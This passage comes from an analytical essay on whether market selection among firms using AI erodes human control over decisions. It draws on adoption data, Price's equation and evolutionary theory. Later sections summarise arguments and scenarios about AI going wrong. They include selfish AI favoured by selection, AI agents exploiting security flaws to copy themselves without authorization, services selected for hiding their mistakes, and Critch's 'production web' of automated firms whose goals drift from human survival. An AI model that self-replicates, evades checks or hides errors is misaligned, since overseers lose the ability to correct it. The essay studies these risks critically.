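A faster environment therefore favours selection only if new firms speed up enough to match it. This is doubtful for accounting firms, because AI can prepare accounts overnight but clients may take years to change accountants. *Evolutionary Logics* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which competition between organizations takes a very long time to settle, and a weaker strategy can survive if it gains a large enough foothold early on. If neither old nor new firms can keep up, luck matters more. *Evolutionary Logics* also describes a model by Denrell, Liu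 and Le Mens in which selection can even work against the most skilled firms, because chance events with lasting effects explain most of the very best results.

Whether a firm adapts also depends on how far its old structure is from the best new one. If it can get there through a series of steps that each pay for themselves, it will probably adapt. If every intermediate structure costs more than either the old or the new one, as in the sudden case, an established firm has to take a large risk or stay as it is, while a new firm can start with the new structure.

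Clients and investors must also be willing to move their money. Barnett's research, which *Evolutionary Logics* also reviews, suggests that large organizations can have institutional advantages that let them survive even when they compete weakly. A big accounting firm with long-standing contracts and a trusted name might survive for years against cheaper AI-native rivals. Selection would then act mainly on small firms, which have less protection.

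Finally, established firms must be unable to buy or imitate the newcomers. The partners of the accounting firm could open a separate company where no human signs off on the work, move their clients to it one by one and close the old firm. This would be adaptation, even though business records would show one firm opening and another closing.

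## What data on firms show so far

Researchers have fairly good evidence on how many firms use AI and on what has changed inside them. They know less about firms started since AI tools became common. They know very little about whether AI affects which firms grow and which close, though this evidence is the most important to the argument about selection.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent of firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 per cent had by late 2025. When the Bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, the rate jumped to about 18 per cent. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that republishes the Bureau's figures, gives 17.3 per cent for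 mid-November 2025 and 24.6 per cent for early October 2026.

The Bureau has since changed "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The rate was 25.0 per cent at the start of November, so the new wording doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

Other sources give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 per cent of firms use AI. NBER's summary of the same research, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, gives a figure of 78 per cent for the United States. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September. That figure apparently comes from data on customers of the payments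 company Ramp.

Most of the gap comes from firm size. In the Richmond Fed interview *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), the economist John Haltiwanger explains that 90 per cent of US firms have fewer than 20 employees, while the executive surveys give more weight to large firms. Willison calculates from the Census data that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine. A rate weighted by size is more useful for asking who controls an industry, because Price's equation also weights firms this way. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms in the Bureau's detailed supplement of November 2025 to January 2026 used AI, but that those firms had 32 per cent of the employees.

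The spread of AI among large firms must be almost entirely adaptation by existing firms. Their rate of use rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October, and very few firms reach 250 employees within eight months of opening. Small firms open and close more often, but turnover probably explains only part of the increase among them. If a tenth of all firms closed in a year and the same number opened, and 40 per cent of the new firms used AI but only 15 per cent of the closing ones did, turnover would add 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The actual increase was 7.3 points in under a year.

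### Changes inside existing firms

In the Census supplement, 57 per cent of firms that used AI had it in three business functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 per cent) and strategy and business development (45 per cent). Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to augment their staff's tasks.

AI rarely led to job cuts. Tabarrok reports that 2.0 per cent of firms said AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, and 2.3 per cent said it had increased it. These seem to be percentages of firms that use AI, because two years earlier 5.4 per cent reported an effect in one direction or the other, when only about 5 per cent of all firms used AI. If they are instead percentages of all firms, AI reduced employment at about one in nine of the firms that use it.

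*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to have cut jobs if they used AI in more functions or invested more in changing their operations. Among firms similar in both respects, the number of tasks that staff used AI for made no clear difference. This fits the distinction between buying software and reorganizing a firm around it.

None of these figures measures human control. A firm counts as a user whether its AI drafts emails or approves payments. AI described as "augmenting" workers may also leave them little control, because a reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes may still count as augmented.

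In a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 financial executives, most of them at US firms. Executives at large companies expected AI to reduce their workforce in 2026, while those at smaller ones expected slight growth. The executives also expected that, over three years, routine clerical jobs would shrink mostly at large firms and skilled technical jobs would grow mostly at small ones. Baslandze and colleagues infer that workers may move between firms more than between jobs in the same firm. This is some evidence of jobs shifting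 between firms, but the survey measured expectations, and a large firm that cuts clerical staff may not lose any customers.

*AI, Productivity, and Work*, a later column by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), describes adoption as widespread but shallow, with most adopters renting AI from outside providers, which old firms can do as easily as new ones. But all of these surveys reach only firms still in business, so they would miss any firm that closed because a rival used AI better.

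### Early losses in American factories

More detailed evidence comes from manufacturing, though it predates generative AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census data on tens of thousands of businesses from 2017 and 2021. Industrial AI then meant systems such as machine vision that checks products for defects. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.33 per cent less productive than similar plants. When the same firms were followed from 2012 to 2017, the loss was about 2 per cent.

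A third method gives a loss of 44 per cent. It uses the fact that plants adopted more AI when their managers reported no lack of AI expertise, and assumes that this expertise affected productivity only through AI use. The estimate applies to the roughly 3 per cent of sampled plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise. These plants were much less likely than average to be highly digitalized. Even if the assumption holds, 44 per cent is a poor guide to what a typical plant would lose.

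Productivity fell most in older plants. In plants at least 25 years old, AI led managers to abandon established practices, especially performance reviews that involved frontline staff and efforts to make staff aware of production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that the loss of these practices explains roughly half of the productivity decline in these plants. Inertia theory predicts this kind of harm when an old organization changes its core technology. The result also comes closer than the adoption surveys to measuring human control, because frontline staff lost part of their role in monitoring production. This happened inside plants that stayed open, so it was adaptation rather than market selection.

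In one study, firms that had adopted AI early grew faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker from 2017 to 2021, and younger firms gained the most. The study compared only firms that survived until 2021. Without figures on closures, it can't show whether market selection favoured AI, because adopters as a group could have either gained or lost market share. Suppose 100 equally large firms adopt AI, 20 close, and the rest grow by 10 per cent. Together they are now the size of 88 of the original firms. Another 100 firms of the same size don't adopt, 5 close, and the rest grow by 2 per cent, for a total of 96.9. In this example, adopters lose market share even though the surviving adopters grow five times as fast as the surviving non-adopters.

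### New firms

People who start a business in the United States usually apply for a tax number, so applications are an early sign of entry. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared applications in 19 sectors in October 2022, the last month before ChatGPT, with those in March 2026. An existing index scores how exposed each sector's work is to AI, from −2.00 for agriculture to 2.04 for finance. The line that best fits the data is

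percentage change in applications = 13.2 + 15.0 × exposure

Professional services, the sector that includes accountants, has an exposure of 1.71, so the line predicts growth of 39 per cent. Applications grew by 46 per cent, from 52,600 to 76,700 a month. For construction, with an exposure of −1.10, the line predicts a fall of 3 per cent, but applications grew by 7 per cent. The line fits the data loosely. For finance, the most exposed sector, it predicts growth of 44 per cent, but applications grew by 7 per cent.

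Gallacher also estimated the gap between more and less exposed sectors month by month. There was no gap before ChatGPT's release. A small one opened in early 2023, faded, and came back in spring 2024. From May 2024 it was statistically significant every month and tended to widen through the end of the data. The timing would fit the arrival of AI agents that can carry out whole workflows, though Gallacher doesn't test this explanation.

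The result has weaknesses. The effect is not significant when a single estimate covers the whole period after ChatGPT's release, which Gallacher attributes to the weak effect in the early months. The relationship also almost disappears when the economy is split into 83 narrower industries with equal weight, though it returns when larger industries count for more.

Remote work is a more serious problem. The sectors most exposed to AI are nearly the same as those where people can work from home (the correlation is 0.91). When Gallacher included both measures for the narrower industries, remote work had a strong positive association with applications, while the estimate for AI became negative but was not statistically significant. Gallacher replies that jobs done on a computer are suited to both AI and remote work, so controlling for remote work removes part of AI's real effect. The timing offers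 some support for this, since remote work was already common in 2022 and the gap widened mainly from 2024. But some other trend in computer-based industries could have produced the same pattern.

These new businesses may also be very small. Gallacher repeated the calculation for applicants who said they planned to pay wages, and the line became −27.6 + 10.9 × exposure. This line predicts a fall in planned-wage applications at every level of exposure in the data, with smaller falls in more exposed sectors. Even for finance, the predicted fall is about 5 per cent. In the Richmond Fed interview, Haltiwanger describes a new surge of applications in 2025 and 2026 that has passed the pandemic peak. He sees some growth in businesses likely to hire but a "dramatic increase" in those likely to have no employees. His working hypothesis is that AI can do much of the support work that would otherwise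 need staff.

In *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, Bowen (2026) reports a similar trend in data from Gusto, the small-business payroll company where Bowen works. In information and professional services, firms that opened in 2024 had about 6 per cent fewer employees after a year than those that opened in 2023. The difference was about 16 per cent in the San Francisco Bay Area, and there was no significant difference in other industries. Bowen thinks AI is the most likely cause, partly because falling interest rates should have helped the 2024 firms hire. But the analysis compares only two years, and tighter funding for software startups would also have affected these industries and cities most.

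*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined all new company registrations in China from 2021 to 2024 and found that generative AI mainly encouraged small firms to enter. The effect was strongest in areas where more people had AI skills.

More entry doesn't necessarily mean much more selection. A newcomer changes an industry's average only in proportion to its market share. In the earlier example, an AI-native firm that took 20 per cent of the market lowered the average share of decisions made by people by 0.108. If a thousand one-person firms together took 1 per cent, and people made just as few of their decisions, they would lower it by 0.01 × (0.64 − 0.10) = 0.0054. They might even raise it, because a person who leaves a large accounting firm to work alone with AI may decide far more about the business than before. An application for a tax number doesn't show whether the new business raises or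 lowers the average, or whether it ever won a client.

### Which firms grow

Several studies test whether firms that use AI grow faster than others. For *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to search companies' calls with investors for statements that the company was deploying AI. They paired 1,296 listed adopters with similar non-adopters in the same sector.

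Before ChatGPT, revenue at the adopters grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than at the firms they were paired with, with no clear difference in employment. Afterwards, employment at the adopters grew about 0.7 points more slowly. Their revenue grew 0.7 points faster, but the margin of error runs from about 0.9 points slower to 2.4 points faster, so there is no clear difference in revenue. These figures therefore provide little evidence of selection, if selection means gaining customers.

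Rice and Guerrini suggest that AI could increase market concentration, because medium-sized adopters slowed their hiring while large ones showed no measurable change. But slower hiring isn't a loss of market share. Revenue growth in the same results, which pool the years before and after ChatGPT's release, fell at both medium-sized and large adopters and hardly changed at small ones.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the payments that 21,559 US firms made to AI companies through Ramp with the firms' employment records. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The top third of adopters by AI spending per employee had 10.2 per cent more staff over the two years after adoption than comparable firms that adopted later. The other adopters showed no significant change.

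The two studies' results may differ because they cover different firms. Ramp's customers are probably more technology-minded than most firms, and the gains were concentrated in the information sector. Adopters were also larger and growing faster before they bought any AI. Kharazian and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing early adopters with later ones, but a startup that has just raised money may buy a lot of AI and hire many people in the same month without either causing the other.

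Firms' productivity seems to be diverging, which would support the premise that AI widens the differences between organizations. According to a summary by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, Babina and colleagues found that from 2018 to 2024, firms whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) estimate in *AI, Productivity, Innovation* that AI raised productivity by 8.87 per cent at firms that adopted it and lowered it by 0.7 per cent at those that did not.

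The surveyed executives saw much smaller effects, perhaps because the studies measure different things. Babina's review of the field, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (2026), warns that data on inventing AI, building it in-house and buying it can lead to different conclusions. Hiring AI specialists, for example, is quite different from paying for a chatbot. A gap in productivity leads to selection only if customers or investors act on it.

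### How to measure selection directly

None of these studies divides a change in an industry into selection and adaptation:

| Study | Change inside firms | Growth compared with other firms | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Yes, as executives report it | No | No | No |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Yes, as executives report it | Expected jobs only | No | No |
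| McElheran and colleagues | Yes | Survivors only | No | No |
| Gallacher | No | No | Mostly applications | No |
| Bowen | No | No | Size of new firms | No |
| *AI as "Co-founder"* | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rice and Guerrini | Yes | Listed companies only | No | No |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Employment only | Employment only | No | No |

The Kansas City Fed has split US productivity growth into the contributions of different industries and compared these with how much each industry uses AI. But an industry's contribution combines all the changes among its firms, so the calculation can't show how much growth came from firms improving and how much came from firms displacing their rivals.

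Most of the data for a full decomposition already exist. The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database records the employment and revenue of nearly every US firm with employees, as well as when each one opens and closes. McElheran and colleagues have linked it to an earlier survey on AI. Researchers could do the same with the 2025–2026 supplement, which the Bureau sent to about 1.2 million firms, and follow those firms for several years. Gallacher notes that studies of how long the newest businesses survive will need this confidential database and will have to wait until it covers those businesses.

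The data do not include a measure of human control. The Bureau could ask whether a person must approve certain decisions, such as setting a price, hiring someone or paying a supplier, before they take effect. It would have to ask the same firms again two or three years later, and ask new firms in their first year. Researchers could then calculate the average share of decisions made by people in each industry and divide any change into its parts.

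If market selection were reducing human control, firms where people approve fewer decisions would take revenue from others in the same industry. New firms would have less human approval than average, firms that closed would have had more, and firms that stayed open would have changed relatively little. If firms were adapting instead, most of the decline in human approval would occur inside surviving firms, and the firms that opened and closed would have levels of approval similar to the rest. To show that AI had increased the role of selection, researchers would also need comparable data from before AI, or at least from industries that had barely begun to use it.

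The results could also go against both accounts. Human approval might not fall, or firms that kept more of it might gain customers.

Even this study would miss some of the newest firms. The Bureau's survey and database cover businesses with employees, but the fastest growth in applications is among businesses that are likely to have none. A bookkeeping service consisting of one owner and a set of AI agents could take hundreds of clients from established firms. The database would record those firms shrinking or closing, but not the business that replaced them.

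## Whether organizations inherit traits well enough to evolve

Suppose a bookkeeping service with one owner and a set of AI agents takes 200 clients from older firms. The average amount of human review in the trade falls once. Whether it keeps falling depends partly on how closely new services copy the first. If they copy it closely, and later founders copy the most successful of them, small differences can add up to a kind of firm that nobody designed. Biologists explain eyes and wings by this kind of cumulative evolution. If each founder starts from scratch, the market still selects better firms over worse ones, but small differences don't accumulate from one generation of firms to the next.

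### Selection without evolution

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that selection sorts corporations but doesn't accumulate improvements in them. Incompetent companies go bankrupt, so the surviving ones are more competent on average. Similarly, stars that explode early are missing from the night sky, so the visible ones tend to last longer. But a long-lived star doesn't pass its longevity on to other stars, so astronomers don't expect to find complicated machinery inside stars that helps them burn longer.

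Yudkowsky lists the conditions that together produce complex adaptations. Things must replicate, and they must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. The characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction and pass accurately down many generations. New individuals must frequently make up a large part of the population, and these conditions must all hold through many rounds.

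Of the conditions for evolution, corporations fall furthest short on inheritance. DNA passes from parent to child with about one error per 100 million bases, so a gene of 1,000 bases has an even chance of lasting some 69,000 generations without an error. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied when the company founds another. If a practice had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each founding, 41 per cent of a company's great-great-grandchildren would still have it, and only 11 per cent of its descendants after ten generations. The effects of selection more than ten generations back would mostly be lost.

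Corporations have also had too little time. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, using the standard approximation 2 × ln(population) / advantage. Only then can a second gene that depends on the first begin to spread. Yudkowsky thinks corporations would be at most ten generations into their evolution even if they copied themselves perfectly. In the American studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of employment is in plants less than ten years old. At that rate, a full turnover takes about four decades, and 768 turnovers would take about 30,000 years.

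Yudkowsky therefore attributes most of a firm's complexity to human design. A complex feature might take hundreds of bits to specify, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Managers can introduce such a feature in one step, while bankruptcies contribute only a handful of bits. The essayist Gwern Branwen explains in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that bankruptcies contribute so little because a company makes millions of decisions, and nobody can tell from its failure alone whether the cause was the wrong accountant, too little research or a new regulation.

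### When one round is enough

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that these conditions may be necessary for complex new structures, but that selection can have drastic effects without producing any. The commenter imagined tiny robots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If that circuit broke in one robot, and its copies inherited the fault, they would multiply without limit. The fault is simple, and one round of selection would be enough to spread it.

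Dropping human sign-off is a change of this kind, because it removes a part of the firm without requiring a new one. If a firm without sign-off already exists, as in the opening example, the trait doesn't have to evolve. Selection only has to increase the market share of that firm or others like it.

This can still be slow. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a population in which a few individuals already behave in the way that suits a changed environment and the rest do not. If behaviour is fixed, the expected time for the population to adapt grows roughly as

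ln(1 / *q*) / Δ

where *q* is the initial share of the well-adapted type and Δ is its advantage in logarithmic growth per generation. When *q* is zero, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation. Suppose accounting firms without human review start with 1 per cent of the market, and their size relative to the other firms grows by 20 per cent a year. They reach half of the market in about 25 years. If they start with 0.01 per cent, it takes about 50 years. If their relative size grows by 50 per cent a year, these times fall to 11 and 23 years.

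No firm in this example has to reproduce, because a firm that grows without changing carries its traits into a larger share of the market. Inertia can therefore partly substitute for biological heredity. However, sorting can't move an industry's average beyond its most extreme firm. If people make at least 40 per cent of the decisions at every existing firm, the average can't fall below 40 per cent, however clients move among those firms, unless someone founds a firm where people decide less or changes an existing one.

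Lo and Zhao also consider a population in which the badly adapted type learns, closing a fixed fraction of its gap each generation and passing the improvement on. The population can then adapt even if no individual starts with the right behaviour, but selection weakens as the two types become more alike. If the older accounting firms closed a fifth of the gap every year, 11 per cent of it would remain after ten years, and clients would have little reason to switch. Learning of this kind resembles real firms more closely than fixed behaviour does, although the evidence on inertia suggests that firms learn more slowly when it comes to their core features.

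### Routines as genes

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that routines play roughly the same role in firms as genes do in organisms. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as how an accounting firm matches invoices to bank statements. Routines can outlast the people who perform them, and a growing firm can repeat them in a new office. Firms create variation when they search for better routines. But staff often can't fully explain a routine they know how to perform, so another firm that tries to copy it may miss an important part.

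Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about what companies pass on and how accurately. One cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan, broadly defined, as the thing that evolves. Another doubted that business plans copy accurately, because people understand the same concept differently. A third pointed out that companies also pass on employees, documents and computer programs, and that much of this is digital.

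Branwen argues that corporations vary and undergo selection but can't replicate. A spin-off may lack whatever made its parent successful, an acquired company keeps its own character, and a company may not even stay like its younger self. If firms copied routines well, the best firms should have taken over by now, and Branwen asks why all businesses aren't descendants of one extremely efficient company of 50 years ago. Large differences in efficiency between companies persist, so selection has plenty to act on.

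Retail chains are a partial exception. A chain can open hundreds of similar shops, and a franchise gives each new owner a manual and a supplier list. This kind of copying works best for tasks simple enough to standardize, and much less well for a team of experienced auditors. Branwen also asks why excellent companies don't take over one industry after another, and even a very good chain tends to stay in its own trade.

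Firms also copy their competitors, which biologists would call horizontal transmission because the trait doesn't come from a parent. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that frequent horizontal transmission tangles the lines of descent and weakens natural selection. If every accounting firm could copy its best rival within a month, good practices would spread quickly, but no firm would gain much from having them first.

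### AI firms that can be copied

Software copies exactly, which could remove the obstacle that Branwen describes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines companies in which AI systems that can do almost anything a person can do hold every job, including management. Patel is "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work. It gives five mechanisms:

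- **Copying.** A company could run a million copies of its best engineer, with all of that engineer's unwritten knowledge. It could also copy whole teams that are known to work well together.
- **Merging.** A central AI could absorb what its copies had learned from customers and projects.
- **Scaling.** The cost of filling a job would be the cost of the computing power, so a company could spend far more on the most valuable decisions. Patel suggests $100 billion a year for the AI that runs Google.
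- **Distillation.** The central AI could produce specialized copies for particular jobs.
- **Evolution.** Culture and skill would be copied along with the staff, so a successful firm could serve as the template for new ones.

A copy of an organization would be incomplete even if it had the same staff and procedures. A copied accounting firm, for example, would open without the original's clients or reputation, and perhaps without a licence. These are much of what makes an established firm hard to displace.

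Patel also expects intellectual property to become the essence of the firm. A competitor could hire or copy equally skilled engineers but could not legally take the company's own models and data. An owner could then copy a firm almost perfectly, while rivals could copy very little. Traits would pass mainly from a firm to its copies, as they pass from parent to offspring in most animals, and a better firm would keep its advantage for longer. Selection could be considerably stronger than among human firms.

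Exact copying creates a different problem. Yudkowsky gives the example of self-replicating machines whose encrypted instructions become useless if a single bit changes. Every working machine is identical, so the population hardly evolves. Identical copies of a firm would likewise differ only in luck and circumstances, so their owner would have to vary them on purpose for them to evolve.

An owner could do this on a large scale. Choosing the best of 1,000 versions of a bookkeeping service supplies at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Monthly rounds would supply up to 120 bits a year, so selection could produce a feature of several hundred bits within a few years. The real figure would be much lower, because one month's profits depend heavily on chance. Adding versions also has diminishing returns. In the easiest case that Lo and Zhao analyse, the contribution of search to the speed of adaptation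 is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

for *n* versions, which is 2.9 for 10 versions and 5.2 for 100.

They also show that if the test for choosing the best version is wrong, testing more versions only brings the population to the wrong behaviour faster. A bookkeeping company that kept the services with the fewest complaints might end up with the ones that hid their mistakes best. Natural selection acts on real results and can correct this, though perhaps slowly. Patel, following Branwen, gives the market this corrective role. A very large company can plan internally but still needs profits and losses to show whether its plans work, which is one reason Patel doubts that a single firm must take over the economy.

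### Does selection make AI selfish?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from much weaker conditions for evolution than Yudkowsky does. The paper is mainly about AI systems, but its argument depends on competition between companies. It uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The first is variation, which AI systems will have because users want different things from them. The second is retention, meaning that new versions resemble earlier ones. Imitating an earlier system or reusing its training data is enough, so exact copying isn't required. The third is differential fitness, meaning that some versions spread more than others, as useful products do.

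Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, a company might tell its AI agent "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". That agent has more options, so it will sometimes outperform a more restricted one, and other companies will copy it. Companies also stop checking their AI systems when months pass without an error. Hendrycks expects these pressures to shape AI quickly because AI generations can be very short, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

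Boudry and Friederich object to both steps. Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and a population can meet them strongly or barely. Boudry and Friederich borrow a "Darwinian space" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately they copy and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Bacteria are a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while empires are a marginal one because they grow and shrink but have no distinct offspring.

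They object to the second step, arguing that selection produces selfishness mainly when it is blind. Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made most of them gentle and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to build and release. Boudry (2025), in an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, adds that fierce competition between companies doesn't necessarily make their products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers demand it.

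*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) likewise distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which they do not. But *Reply to Boudry* (Müller and colleagues, 2026) argues that breeding can fail too, because breeders can test only how a complex AI system behaves and may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. It also cites experiments in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorization, which could turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem one.

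The first objection is convincing when applied to organizations. Accounting firms met Lewontin's conditions long before AI, so knowing that they meet them does little to help predict how fast or how far selection will change the industry. The comparison with dogs is less helpful, because a market has no single breeder who decides how much human review the whole trade will have. Aviation may also be an unusually favourable case, because a crash directly harms passengers, who are the airline's customers, whereas a bank that relied on faulty accounts may bear a loss that the accountant's client doesn't. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition among companies can lead to results that no company intended.

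### When firms rent the same models

Most adopters rent their AI from outside providers. If firms everywhere use the same few models, they may become more alike, which would weaken selection among them. In the two-firm example, selection lowered the average share of decisions made by people by 6 percentage points. If the firms' shares had differed by 5 percentage points instead of 40, the same movement of clients would have lowered the average by 0.75 percentage points.

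*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that natural selection alone makes a population more uniform, and that living things restore variation through mutation and recombination. The paper argues that monolithic AI models have no natural equivalent of these processes. Hendrycks expects more variety, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt general models to their own needs and because groups of different AI systems often make better decisions than one system. Which effect is larger depends on how much firms customize the models they rent, which adoption rates don't measure.

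Firms that share a model can also differ in how willing they are to let it decide, as the opening example shows. Sharing a model could even make that difference more important, because if two firms' accounts are equally accurate before review, clients have few other things to compare besides the price and delay of the review.

Meanwhile, selection among the models themselves could grow. Suppose that three models serve an entire accounting industry, and that firms follow each model's default settings on when to ask a person:

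| Model | Share of the market served | Share of decisions made by people |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 60% |
| Y | 30% | 50% |
| Z | 20% | 30% |

The average share of decisions made by people is 0.51. The share is 0.60 at firms using model X and 0.30 at firms using model Z, so if firms with 20 per cent of the market switch from X to Z, the average falls by 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.06. Among models, this fall is entirely selection, because Z grew and X shrank. Among accounting firms, it is entirely adaptation, because the firms changed supplier and no client moved, so a study that looked only at the firms would find no selection.

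One update by a provider can also change every firm that uses its model. If the company behind X altered the default so that people made 40 per cent of decisions instead of 60, the average would fall by 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, a larger drop than the switch from X to Z caused. In Price's equation, this would also count as adaptation by the accounting firms, even if their partners never discussed it.

### Which firms could evolve

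The table applies Yudkowsky's conditions to firms run by people, firms that use both people and AI, and the fully automated firms that Patel imagines. The last column is speculative.

| Condition | Human firms | Mixed firms | Fully automated firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replicate | Rarely, apart from chains and franchises | In part: software copies, but staff do not | Yes, except for clients, licences and reputation |
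| Their characteristics vary | Yes, with large and lasting gaps in efficiency | Yes, though shared models may narrow the gaps | Only if someone varies the copies |
| Their reproduction varies | Somewhat: most found no other firm | Probably more, as founding becomes cheaper | Potentially a great deal |
| Characteristics stay correlated with reproduction | Weakly, because markets change and luck matters | Perhaps less, if AI changes what works every few months | Unknown |
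| Inheritance is accurate over many generations | No | For software and written procedures only | Yes, unless the underlying model is replaced |
| New firms often make up much of the population | No: turnover takes decades | Faster where clients switch easily | Possible, if clients switch quickly |
| All of this lasts for many rounds | No | Unlikely soon | Possible |

Human firms fail most of the conditions, so Yudkowsky's conclusion about them still looks right. Mixed firms meet more of the conditions, but competitors can often rent the parts that copy well. A founder who copies a successful mixed firm gets exact copies of its software and written procedures, but has to find new staff, who may use them differently.

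Fully automated firms could meet all seven conditions, but customers might slow their evolution. Yudkowsky notes that limited resources don't produce evolution unless a large part of the population keeps dying and freeing up those resources. A company could copy its accounting firm in seconds, but the copy would need clients, and most potential clients already have an accountant. If clients take ten years to switch, a generation of accounting firms will also take about ten years, however fast the software runs.

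Evolution could be much faster inside a company. Patel suggests that an automated firm might give more capital, computing power and labour to the departments that perform best. A company with 1,000 AI bookkeeping services could do this every week by moving existing clients from weaker services to stronger ones. Its managers, human or AI, would decide what counted as good performance, while market selection would act only on the company's overall results.

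## What market selection leaves of human steering

Competition takes control away from people only if selection favours organizations with less human control. In Price's equation, this means a negative covariance between a firm's fitness and the share of its important decisions that people make. The covariance was −0.06 in the example with two accounting firms, but only because the example assumed that clients moved to the firm with less human control. Recent surveys and payment records don't measure human control, so nobody knows the sign of the covariance in real industries. It depends on whether firms gain or lose more by keeping people in charge.

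### Why human control might be a handicap

In the opening example, the sign-off cost clients $400 a month and caused a week's delay. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, predicts that oversight will become less worthwhile over time. People will often be the slowest part of any process they have to approve. They will also have little reason to overrule the AI, because they will know that its judgment is better than theirs. Those who argue or cause delays are likely to lose their jobs. All of this could happen even if every AI understood and followed its instructions.

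*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story about where this might lead. Technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions to managers, who soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones, in materials, property, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that can operate without outside input. They replace their workers, giving them generous retirement packages, and sell goods to people very cheaply.

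Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Lawsuits fail because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and the companies' goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The web of companies eventually uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

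Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, because competition keeps replacing whatever slow part remains. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one person wanders off or someone else leads. Persuading a single company to keep people in charge would likewise change very little.

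The story illustrates competitive pressure without estimating it. Its outcome also depends on two separate failures, because companies must automate their decisions and their goals must drift away from what owners and customers want. Competition explains the automation much better than the drift, since a fully automated construction company could match any rival's costs and still pay its shareholders. In the story, the companies' real goals lie in opaque networks that their makers trained during the early software boom. The drift therefore depends on a failure of alignment, in which AI systems do not pursue what the people they work for want.

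How much human review slows a firm's growth matters as much as whether it does. If firms without review grow 20 per cent a year relative to firms with it, the firms with review fall to half their initial size relative to the others in under four years. If the difference is 1 per cent, this takes about 70 years, and laws, tastes and technology will probably have changed several times by then.

### Profit, efficiency and survival

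Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about what markets select. Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms survive by making profits, whatever their managers intend. A firm needs only positive profits, not the largest possible, and it earns them by doing better than its actual competitors, even if every firm performs poorly.

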